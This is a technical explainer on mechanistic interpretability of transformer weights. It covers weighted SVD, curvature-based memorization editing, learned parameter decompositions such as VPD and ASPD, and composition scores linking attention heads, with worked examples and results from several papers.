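Every matrix eventually passed the test, so the result can't distinguish good decompositions from bad ones. Its value depends on how hard the test was to pass, and several parts were easy. One criterion compares the effect of adding a write direction to the stream with that direction's vocabulary projection. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough to meet it, as were two shared tokens between two lists of 20. This criterion applied to only 40 of the 182 matrices, the two in each layer from layer 6 on that write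 to the stream. The software also tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. The value matrix and one of the MLP's input matrices failed in their original form and passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with versions fitted to the model's activity.

Their comparison with ordinary SVD also has a problem. For each write direction, they measured the share of the squared length of the matrix's output that lies along it, then subtracted the share along a random direction. In the output matrix of layer 12's MLP, the blocks averaged 0.122 and ordinary SVD averaged 0.015. But ordinary SVD's write directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1. Both methods get 36 directions for this matrix by default, so ordinary SVD can't average more than 1/36, or 0.028. The blocks can exceed that limit only because directions from different blocks may overlap,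 and 36 directions that average 0.122 must overlap a great deal. Much of the apparent advantage may come from counting similar directions repeatedly.

The steering results are more informative than the pass rate. For the MLP's output matrix, the correlation between a direction's actual effect and its vocabulary projection was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and reached 0.91 in the last layer. This fits the earlier evidence that vocabulary projection works best near the output. Manvi and Tajreen ran no comparable test on the triggers. They did check that each trigger's response predicts how much its block writes along the paired direction, but as they point out, that is true of almost any SVD by construction.

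## Weighting each side by the data the model sees

The attention heads that Franco and colleagues studied often relied on components with small singular values, because a component's effect also depends on how much of its read direction the inputs contain. A small matrix shows how large the difference can be:

W = [[10, 0], [0, 1]]

Suppose the input typically has size 0.01 in the first dimension and 5 in the second. Plain SVD ranks the first direction higher because its singular value is 10, while the second's is 1. But the typical outputs are 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and 1 × 5 = 5, so the second direction produces nearly all of the output. The weights contain no information about the size of the inputs, so an analyst has to measure it by running the model on text.

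### Weighting the input side

The analyst records the inputs x to the matrix over many tokens and computes their covariance matrix C. If the inputs average to zero, C is the average of xxᵀ.

Now suppose the analyst wants to approximate W with a simpler matrix M that has only k rank-one components. Plain SVD finds the M whose entries are closest to W's. A better goal is to keep the outputs close on real inputs, which means minimizing the average of

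‖Wx − Mx‖² = ‖(W − M)x‖².

This average equals the sum of the squared entries of (W − M)C^½, where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The best M therefore comes from the SVD of WC^½ instead of W:

WC^½ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Undoing the weighting gives components of W itself:

W = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …, with rᵢ = C^(−½)vᵢ.

In the example, C^½ has 0.01 and 5 on its diagonal, so WC^½ has 0.1 and 5, and the second direction now comes first. The same interpretation holds for any matrix. Each reading rᵢ · x has an average square of 1, so σᵢ is the typical size of what component i writes. (If the inputs never vary in some direction, C^(−½) doesn't exist, and the analyst has to drop that direction or add a small constant to the diagonal of C.)

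After weighting, the write directions are still perpendicular. They are the eigenvectors of the output covariance WCWᵀ, so they are the principal components of the matrix's outputs. The read directions are still filters, but they no longer have to be perpendicular. Multiplying a read direction rᵢ by C gives the corresponding pattern.

This extra freedom can undo the mixing in the earlier example of two mechanisms, "tea promotes cup" and "coffee promotes mug". Their write directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their read directions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), overlapped, so plain SVD blended the two mechanisms. Suppose that on real text the two readings are uncorrelated, with typical sizes of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee. The output covariance is then [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. Its eigenvectors are the true write directions, and the method also recovers the true read directions. It succeeds because the write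 directions are perpendicular and the two sizes differ. If both sizes were 1, the singular values would tie and the labels would again be arbitrary.

The result also depends on which text the analyst uses to measure C. A component that responds to Python code may look negligible on Wikipedia articles.

### Weighting the output side

A large output can still have little effect on the model's predictions if later layers barely use its direction. Gradients can estimate this effect. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, so that a small change δ in the output changes the loss by about g · δ. Averaging ggᵀ over many tokens gives a matrix G, and the average squared change in the loss is about δᵀGδ.

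The output-weighted counterpart is therefore the SVD of G^½W. Its read directions are perpendicular, but its write directions are not necessarily perpendicular after multiplying by G^(−½) to undo the weighting. An analyst can also weight both sides at once with the SVD of G^½WC^½, which ranks components by their approximate effect on the loss. This ranking assumes that the gradients and inputs vary independently.

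Suppose the loss in the example is sensitive to the first output and almost indifferent to the second:

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 1 |
| Typical input | 0.01 | 5 |
| Typical output | 0.1 | 5 |
| Typical gradient | 4 | 0.01 |
| Typical effect on the loss | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The first direction ranks highest again, for a reason that can't be seen from the weights or the inputs. But gradients also miss some effects, because they describe only small changes. When an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is almost flat and the gradient is close to zero, even if removing the component would shift the head's attention to other tokens.

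### Small singular values that matter

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used random matrices as a baseline to study how often real matrices resemble the example, with important directions at the bottom of the spectrum. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which the singular values of a large random matrix fall. If the shorter side of the matrix is a quarter of the longer one, as in many MLP matrices, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times a common scale. Values outside the range suggest that training has changed the matrix. In a square matrix the range starts at zero, so only large values can fall outside it.

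They examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. For each read direction v of a matrix, they found the eigenvector of the input covariance that matched it best and recorded the dot product. In one of BERT's W_in matrices, the largest and smallest singular values fell outside the random range, and the dot products for their read directions exceeded 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The match was much weaker for the singular values in between. Pythia's MLP matrices showed the same pattern in the layer they examined most closely. In W_O matrices, the singular values mostly stayed within the random range, and the read directions did not closely match any eigenvector.

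This comparison covers only the read side. It also counts a match with any eigenvector, including one along which the inputs hardly vary, so a high score doesn't prove that the direction carries much activity. The removal experiments are more direct. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity the most, but in W_in and W_out, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle.

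When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of singular values from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes/no questions, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs. When they fine-tuned first and removed the same tenth afterward, accuracy fell sharply. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues suggest that pruning small singular values could therefore remove a chat model's alignment training, though they didn't test this.

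Parts of a matrix whose singular values fall within the random range can still be learned. Rotating a matrix's outputs doesn't change its singular values, so training can change what a matrix does without changing its spectrum. Staats and colleagues saw a related effect in a small image classifier trained so that its weights hardly moved from their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of its singular values clearly hurt its performance, while doing the same to a normally trained network had almost no effect.

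### Pairing input and output eigenvectors

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used data from both sides to separate what a model has memorized from what it has learned more generally. Their tool is K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), originally developed to speed up training. It estimates the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss responds when the weights move in a given direction.

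They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B and computed C and G for its MLP matrices, this time without subtracting the mean. Then they did the following for each matrix W:

1. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, and the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of G, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, ….
2. Pair every uᵢ with every vⱼ. Each pair gives a rank-one component uᵢvⱼᵀ, and W contains the amount uᵢᵀWvⱼ of it.
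3. Rank the pairs by λᵢμⱼ, which is the estimated curvature.
4. Keep the top pairs until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest from W.

Unlike the singular components of G^½WC^½, these components take their directions entirely from the data, and W determines only how much of each pair is present. Each read direction also belongs to many pairs. A 3,072 × 768 matrix has about 2.4 million pairs but at most 768 singular components.

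The ranking does not account for how much of a pair the matrix contains, because curvature measures how much the loss would respond if a weight changed by a fixed amount, not what the weight currently contributes. In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are the squares of the typical sizes. The pair that reads the second dimension and writes the first has a curvature of 16 × 25 = 400, the highest by far, although W contains none of it. The component with weight 10 has a curvature of 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016, and the one with weight 1 has 0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025. Curvature therefore ranks the weight-1 component above the weight-10 component, even though the weight-10 component has the larger effect on the loss.

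Earlier work associated memorization with high curvature, because the loss on a memorized passage rises steeply when the relevant weights change. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many texts reverses this association. Each memorized passage has its own steep direction, but that direction is flat for nearly every other text, so its average curvature is low. Directions that many texts use are moderately steep across those texts, so their average curvature is higher. Deleting the low-curvature pairs should therefore remove memorized text first.

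Before editing anything, they checked the input side alone. At the MLP input in layer 22, activity along the bottom half of the input eigenvectors was 23.1% stronger on memorized passages than on other text. Along the top 10% of those eigenvectors, activity was 26% stronger on the other text. The read directions from plain SVD separated the two kinds of text less consistently.

#### Effects on memorization

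They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. To test the edit, they gave the model the start of passages it had previously completed word for word and checked whether it still did so. One set of passages came from the training data and another consisted of historical quotes. They compared the edit with plain SVD pruning and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn which individual weights to delete.

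| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Plain SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit suppressed the quotes much better than BalancedSubnet, which had learned from other passages. But plain SVD, which needs no activations or gradients, did about as well as the curvature edit in this model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that singular vectors may happen to line up with the curvature directions. The curvature edit had a larger advantage over SVD in two other models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it left 27.7% of the quotes intact, while SVD left 39.6%. In an image classifier trained with some deliberately wrong labels, both edits cut recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%.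 Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit, but only to 67.8% with SVD.

Neither edit was free of supervision, because choosing which layers to edit took a search that used known memorized passages.

#### Effects on other tasks

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly. As a share of the unedited model's performance, the edited language model kept:

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
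|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

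Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized the arithmetic problems or computes the answers with directions that few other texts use. The edit can't distinguish these explanations because it deletes a huge number of pairs at once. It is good evidence that low-curvature directions matter more for some tasks than for others, but it doesn't show what any single read or write direction means.

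### Learning the components

All the decompositions so far impose some perpendicular set of directions, which can't work if a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, give a simple case. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three directions, then

⅔(d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ) = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

A matrix that copies three features is therefore identical to one that copies two perpendicular directions. SVD can't describe this matrix as three copying rules. The better description of the model depends on which inputs occur and what later layers do with the outputs.

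Parameter decomposition is an attempt to settle this by learning the components. In its first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), each component spanned the whole model and so took a lot of memory to store. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) switched to rank-one pieces of individual matrices. Researchers tested both mostly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended SPD to a complete small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

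VPD writes each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the components fail to cover. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions can overlap. Many such sums equal W, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It looks for components of which the model needs only a few on any given token.

#### Causal importance

To decide which components are necessary for a token, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network alongside the decomposition. It uses the model's activations to give each component a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 at each token. Removing a component should change the model's output when gᵢ is 1, while removing it fully or partly should have no effect when gᵢ is 0.

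They enforce this by running the model with altered matrices,

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ,

where each multiplier mᵢ can take any value from gᵢ to 1, and m_Δ any value from 0 to 1. An important component therefore stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can be anywhere between absent and fully present. Training penalizes any difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage components that are important on many tokens, and keep Δ small.

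The multipliers have to vary independently because removing all the unimportant components together would be too easy a test. Suppose one component adds (1, 0) to the stream and another adds (−1, 0). Removing only one changes the stream, even though removing both does not, so both are part of what the model computes. A lookup table would also pass the easier test. It would have a made-up component for each training text that reproduces the right output when it acts alone, but these components would interfere with one another as soon as several were switched on.

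#### Adversarial ablation

No one can try every combination of multipliers. SPD drew them at random, but random draws seldom hit the most damaging combinations. VPD also searches for those. It follows the gradient to adjust the multipliers so that the altered model's predictions are as wrong as possible, then trains the components to reduce the resulting error.

The three directions in a plane show why a perfect score is impossible. If the input is d₁, the components for d₂ and d₃ should be irrelevant, but the input's dot product with each direction is −½. Removing both components shrinks the output from d₁ to ⅔d₁. In a large model each such leftover is tiny, but a search can combine thousands of them to change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't aim for complete robustness, and they say they don't know how much is enough.

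#### Results on a 67M-parameter model

They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these were used, and a typical token needed 205. The following table gives the model's loss with different sets of components and without Δ. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

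| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The components add up to nearly the original matrices, but keeping only the 205 that supposedly suffice for a token loses much of what the model learned late in training.

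The robustness results are weaker. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversarial search, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. A longer search therefore finds combinations of "unimportant" components whose removal ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better search during training to help.

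Many components do have a clear trigger. In the second attention layer, one component of W_K responds to the word "it", and a component of W_Q responds to forms of "to be". Such components usually spread across several heads, so an analysis of one head at a time would miss them. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the one text in a set that didn't activate a given component. By this test, VPD's components were about as coherent as the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers. VPD also reconstructed the model better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objective.

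VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 components even when the number available was doubled or quadrupled, whereas transcoders used nearly all the units available. This is the best sign that VPD finds structure in the model instead of just dividing it into smaller and smaller pieces. Some components still combined two unrelated jobs, one for positive readings and one for negative, a problem SVD also has.

#### Replacing one write direction

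Because each component has separate read and write directions, an analyst can change one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a W_out component in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with minus the unembedding vector for "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They needed the minus sign because the component's readings are negative on emoticons. An analyst who looked only at the write side would have left it out and made "o" less likely.

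The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the text more. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this example because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons.

### Tying components to activation features

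VPD judges a component mainly by its effect on the model's final output, which many layers may separate from the matrix in question. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a more local method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). It learns a sparse set of features in the residual stream, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and gives each feature exactly one rank-one component. The component acts only when its feature is active:

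ŷ = sum over active features c of (v_c · x) u_c.

Here x is the matrix's input and ŷ is the reconstruction of its output. Training optimizes ŷ to match the matrix's true output and the features to rebuild the residual stream. About 32 features are active on each token.

The analyst has to choose a side before training starts, because the features can come from the stream before the matrix or after it. Cao and colleagues use the stream before the matrix for W_Q, W_K, W_V and the MLP matrices, pairing those components with features they read. For W_O, they use the stream after attention, pairing its components with features they write, because W_O receives a mixture of information from many positions that the stream at the current position doesn't yet contain. Either side would be possible for the MLP matrices, but they didn't compare the two.

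A component that shares a switch with a feature doesn't necessarily depend on that feature or change it. Cao and colleagues would have preferred to remove each feature and each component in turn and measure the effect on the other, but with tens of thousands of both, that would take too much compute. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that the components add up to W. The components only have to reproduce the outputs on real text, so subtracting one from W may remove too much or too little of a mechanism.

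#### The comparison with VPD

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and ran four tests:

- *Intruder test*: how often a language model spots the text that doesn't belong to a component. Chance is 0.2.
- *Overlap*: how similar the sets of tokens are on which two components are active. Lower is better.
- *Matching*: how closely the texts that activate a component resemble those that activate the output feature it affects most, according to a language model. Chance is 0 and the maximum is 2.
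- *Editing*: how well removing components changes one chosen output feature and spares the others, relative to removing random components. A ratio of 1 is no better than random.

They took the output features from a separate sparse autoencoder to avoid biasing the results toward ASPD by using its own features. They also included a transcoder, a special case of the same method in which one vector both activates a component and serves as its read direction.

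| | Method | GPT-2 Small, W_in, layer 0 | Gemma-2-2B, W_out, layer 13 | Qwen-3-8B, W_O, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Overlap | ASPD | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | Transcoder | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| | VPD | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Matching | ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| | Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
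| | VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Editing | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD clearly beat VPD in the two larger models, where VPD's components were close to random on most tests. ASPD's lead over the transcoder was less consistent.

However, Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced VPD, decomposed all 24 matrices of a four-layer model together, while Cao and colleagues decomposed a single matrix of a much deeper pretrained model. They also used a smaller importance network than they used for a whole model, and three steps of adversarial search per training step. When only one matrix can be ablated, the rest of the network may keep the final output nearly unchanged, which would leave VPD little to learn from. Among the remedies Cao and colleagues tried, ignoring weak importances left VPD near chance on the intruder test in the larger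 models, and giving it ASPD's local reconstruction goal raised its intruder scores only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24. The comparison shows that VPD doesn't transfer easily to single matrices in large models, but how a full decomposition of such a model would perform is still unknown.

The matching test can also give a good component a low score, because it measures whether a component writes the same thing that activates it. The earlier matrix that reads Paris and Lyon and writes French would score low, even though that description is accurate. Gemma's score of 0.30 may therefore mean that its components are poor, or that they are good but turn one concept into another.

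Cao and colleagues found a mild case of such a change when they decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small together. In the MLP of layer 7, a W_in component responds to the names of broadcasters such as NBC, ABC and Fox. The W_out component it interacts with most strongly is active in all kinds of news contexts and feeds features for papers and tabloids.

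## Multiplying weights along a path between components

Labeling a read or write direction with a dictionary requires guessing which vectors the component encounters. An analyst studying a particular pair of components, a source and a target, can skip the dictionary and multiply the matrices between them. The products are effective weights, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Each one gives the change in the target's input, through that path alone, when the source's activity rises by one unit.

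If an earlier neuron writes direction u and a later neuron reads direction v, the effective weight between them is the dot product v · u, and computing it doesn't require labeling either direction.

As with a dictionary of earlier write directions, the product of the weights helps only if the analyst knows what both ends of the path mean. Tokens are the best endpoints because their meaning is known.

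### From token to token through one head

A path from the input tokens to the output logits through one attention head gives the full OV circuit:

W_U · OV · W_E.

Each entry is the amount by which full attention to one source token (its column) raises the logit of one output token (its row). The full QK circuit is

W_Eᵀ · QK · W_E,

with one row for each query token and one column for each key token. Its entries are attention scores. The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the softmax works on each query separately and adding a constant to a whole row changes nothing.

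Elhage and colleagues studied these circuits in transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, where the two circuits and the direct path W_U W_E describe nearly everything the model does. Together the circuits give rules about three tokens. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and promote "mind", and attend from "at" back to "keep" and promote "bay". But the OV circuit's output depends only on the source token, so the head must promote both "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep", which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The team often found such errors in trained heads, and they are hard to see in either circuit alone.

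In deeper models, the raw embedding may be the wrong starting point, so the work on successor heads replaced it with the effective embedding.

### Detecting a head that copies

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries, so analysts need a summary. One common question is whether the head copies, meaning that each token it attends to raises its own logit. Singular values can't answer this, as small matrices for "tea" and "coffee" show:

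| Matrix | Effect | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | Each token promotes itself | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | Each token promotes the other | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] | Each token suppresses itself | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| [[−1, −2], [3, 4]] | Both tokens promote coffee and suppress tea | 5.46, 0.37 | 2, 1 |

The first three matrices have the same singular values because SVD chooses its read and write directions separately, and a singular value measures only how strongly the matrix connects them. An eigenvector must stay on the same line when the matrix is applied. Its eigenvalue is positive if the matrix preserves its direction and negative if the matrix reverses it. The swap matrix sends "tea plus coffee" to itself and "tea minus coffee" to its negative, so it copies the pair as a group but exchanges its members.

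Eigenvalues make sense for the full OV circuit because its inputs and outputs are indexed by the same tokens. The singular values σᵢ alone leave out how the input and output directions align, but the singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ contain this information. The sum of σᵢ(uᵢ · vᵢ) over all components equals the sum of the eigenvalues. It also equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on their own logits.

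By this test, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with their inspection of the circuits' entries. A random matrix would have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. The test isn't conclusive, though. They warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. Both eigenvalues of the last matrix in the table are positive, but "tea" raises coffee's logit by 3 and lowers its own by 1, a problem that checking the diagonal catches.

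The calculation takes little compute because reversing the order of two factors in a matrix product preserves the nonzero eigenvalues. For a head dimension of 64, it requires only the eigenvalues of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

### Links between two heads

A later head can read what an earlier head wrote, a relationship that Elhage and colleagues call composition. If each head had just one component, the product of their matrices would be

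(σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ)(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ) = σ₂σ₁(v₂ · u₁)u₂v₁ᵀ.

The connection between two heads depends on v₂ · u₁, the dot product of the later head's read direction with the earlier head's write direction. Suppose the earlier head reads Paris and Lyon and writes French. If the later head reads French and writes "baguette", the dot product is 1, and the two together map Paris or Lyon to "baguette". If the later head reads German, the dot product is 0, and it receives no signal from the earlier head.

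Real heads have many components, so the composition score measures the whole product:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Here W is the earlier head's OV matrix, R is the later head's reading matrix, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The choice of R depends on which input of the later head the analyst wants to examine:

- Q-composition uses QKᵀ and affects where the later head attends from the current position.
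- K-composition uses QK and affects which positions attract the later head's attention.
- V-composition uses OV and affects what the later head moves.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues used these scores to explain induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "green tea … green", an induction head attends to "tea" and raises its probability as the next token. It can do this because a first-layer head attends from "tea" to the token before it and adds information about "green" at the position of "tea". The induction head computes its key at "tea" from this information and its query from the current "green". It attends to "tea" because the key and query match.

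A high K-composition score shows that the two heads are linked, but not that the link matches a token with itself. To test for matching, the team computed the eigenvalues of the whole path, W_Eᵀ · QK · OV · W_E, where OV belongs to the first-layer head. The eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads. A strong link doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, so they are separate evidence for the explanation.

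The paper's original diagram of the scores contained an error because the software reversed the order of factors to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram shows more composition than the paper first reported. The main K-composition link remains, but two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Splitting the link into components

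Composition scores became much harder to interpret in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested them on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had traced the heads that complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Inhibition heads steer a mover head away from "John", and the mover head copies "Mary". Pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than a known head paired with a random one.

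The composition score between two heads can obscure a real link between individual components. Suppose each head has 64 equally strong components in a stream of 768 dimensions. If the directions of the two heads are unrelated, the score is about 0.036. If one write direction exactly matches one read direction and the rest are unrelated, the score rises only to 0.039, because the norm averages over all 4,096 pairs of directions. Scoring the matching write component alone gives 0.125, more than three times the score of a typical component.

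Merullo and colleagues therefore used SVD to split the earlier head's OV matrix into rank-one components and scored each component against the whole later head. Each inhibition head had a component with an unusually high score. In one layer 8 head, the highest score was five standard deviations above the average. Two components linked a head that detects repeated tokens to the inhibition heads.

They tested these links in several ways:

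- **Removing a component.** They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally reduced this by 7–14%, though one of the four heads had little effect.
- **Keeping only one component.** When each inhibition head kept just its highest-scoring component, the average inhibition fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When each kept the component with the largest singular value instead, it fell to 0.04.
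- **Setting the output by hand.** Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the component's write direction moved the mover head's attention to either the first or the second name, depending on the multiple. Components without a strong link didn't have this effect.
- **Swapping between prompts.** Exchanging activity along these directions between closely matched prompts removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead in the logits and changed the answer in 35% of cases. A direction optimized for this task achieved 111.5% and 45.1%.

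The third test also showed that the component's output indicates a position in the list of names, whichever names the list contains, so a token list could not have described it.

The same directions help explain a failure on longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it name the missing one. They could direct the mover head to different items by choosing a point in the space of three inhibition components. With more than about nine objects, the regions for the items became small and fragmented. With three objects, setting the components according to the correct item's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This requires knowing where the answer is, so it is more a test of the mechanism than a practical improvement.

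The method also found a head that earlier work hadn't connected to the mover head. Its attention to nouns that fit the current verb, such as "book" after "reading", averages about 35%, compared with 5% for nouns that don't fit. Adding this head's write direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the same tokens only from 9% to 12%, and inconsistently. Multiplying the weights identified a promising pair of heads, but working out what passed between them required experiments on text.

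K-composition was an exception. No single component stood out in the link between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because the link has to transmit which token came before, and distinguishing thousands of tokens takes many directions, while distinguishing the first of two names from the second takes only one.

### Scoring every pair of heads

Another way to clean up the scores is to ignore the singular values. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that a few strong directions can dominate a composition score, and that common ways of simplifying the weights before analysis change the score substantially. Their projection kernel measures the overlap between the space one head writes to and the space another head reads from, counting every direction equally. For example,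 two 64-dimensional spaces score 5 if they share five perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular.

The two measures mostly agree overall but not on the strongest pairs. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, their rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. An analyst who looks only at the strongest links will therefore get a different circuit depending on the measure. The projection kernel's top links included more of the heads already known from the name task, which favors it on that task. But it gives equal weight to a head's main direction and to one the head hardly uses.

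*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) keeps the singular values and improves the baseline instead. If the directions of the two sides were random, C² would average exactly 1/d_model, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 Small, 55% of head pairs had K-composition scores at least two standard deviations above this level, and 34% were at least two below it. Because scoring above chance is too easy a test in a trained model, Wang compared each pair with others of the same type and the same distance in layers, which left 1,051 exceptional links out of 28,512.

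Clustering these links put all five known induction heads in one group of 30. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched sets of random heads. Replacing only the five induction heads' outputs removed 60.8%. The weights thus helped identify useful heads that testing each head individually had missed. Wang chose to ablate this group because it contained heads with a known role, so the weights did not reveal the group's function.

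The map also ranked one previous-token head as the strongest K-composition source for every induction head, but Merullo and colleagues found no standout component in that head's link to an induction head. Both results make sense if the link is strong but spread over many directions.

### Links between features

Neurons and heads can each do several unrelated jobs, so some analysts use the features of transcoders as the ends of a path. Each transcoder feature has a read direction, its encoder vector, and a write direction, its decoder vector. An earlier feature contributes

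(earlier feature's activation) × (earlier write direction · later read direction)

to the later feature's input at the same position. The second factor comes entirely from the weights.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these products in a method called WeightLens, which describes features as follows:

1. Compare the feature's read direction with the token embeddings and keep tokens with unusually high scores.
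2. Compare it with the write directions of features in earlier layers, and add the tokens that describe any feature with an unusually strong link.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself and discard those that don't activate the feature.

One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to forms of "all". To check its links to other features, the team built an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The graph traces the contributions to the feature on that specific prompt. Two of the strongest links in the weights, to features in layers 16 and 18, also appeared in the graph. The layer-18 feature responds to "all" too, and its read direction matches the embeddings of "All", "all" and "ALL".

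For the same layer-20 feature, the direct comparison with token embeddings failed. Its top tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated the feature. In the graph, the largest contribution came from the embedding of "all", at 8.91, followed by the layer-18 feature at 8.03. The two analyses aren't fully comparable, because the graph also counts what the embedding contributes through attention heads, which the direct comparison leaves out.

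The validation step removes such errors but can also remove real links. For example, a layer-3 feature that responds to plotting code has a strong link from a layer-2 feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word alone activates the layer-3 feature, so WeightLens discards both words, although the link may matter when the surrounding text is code.

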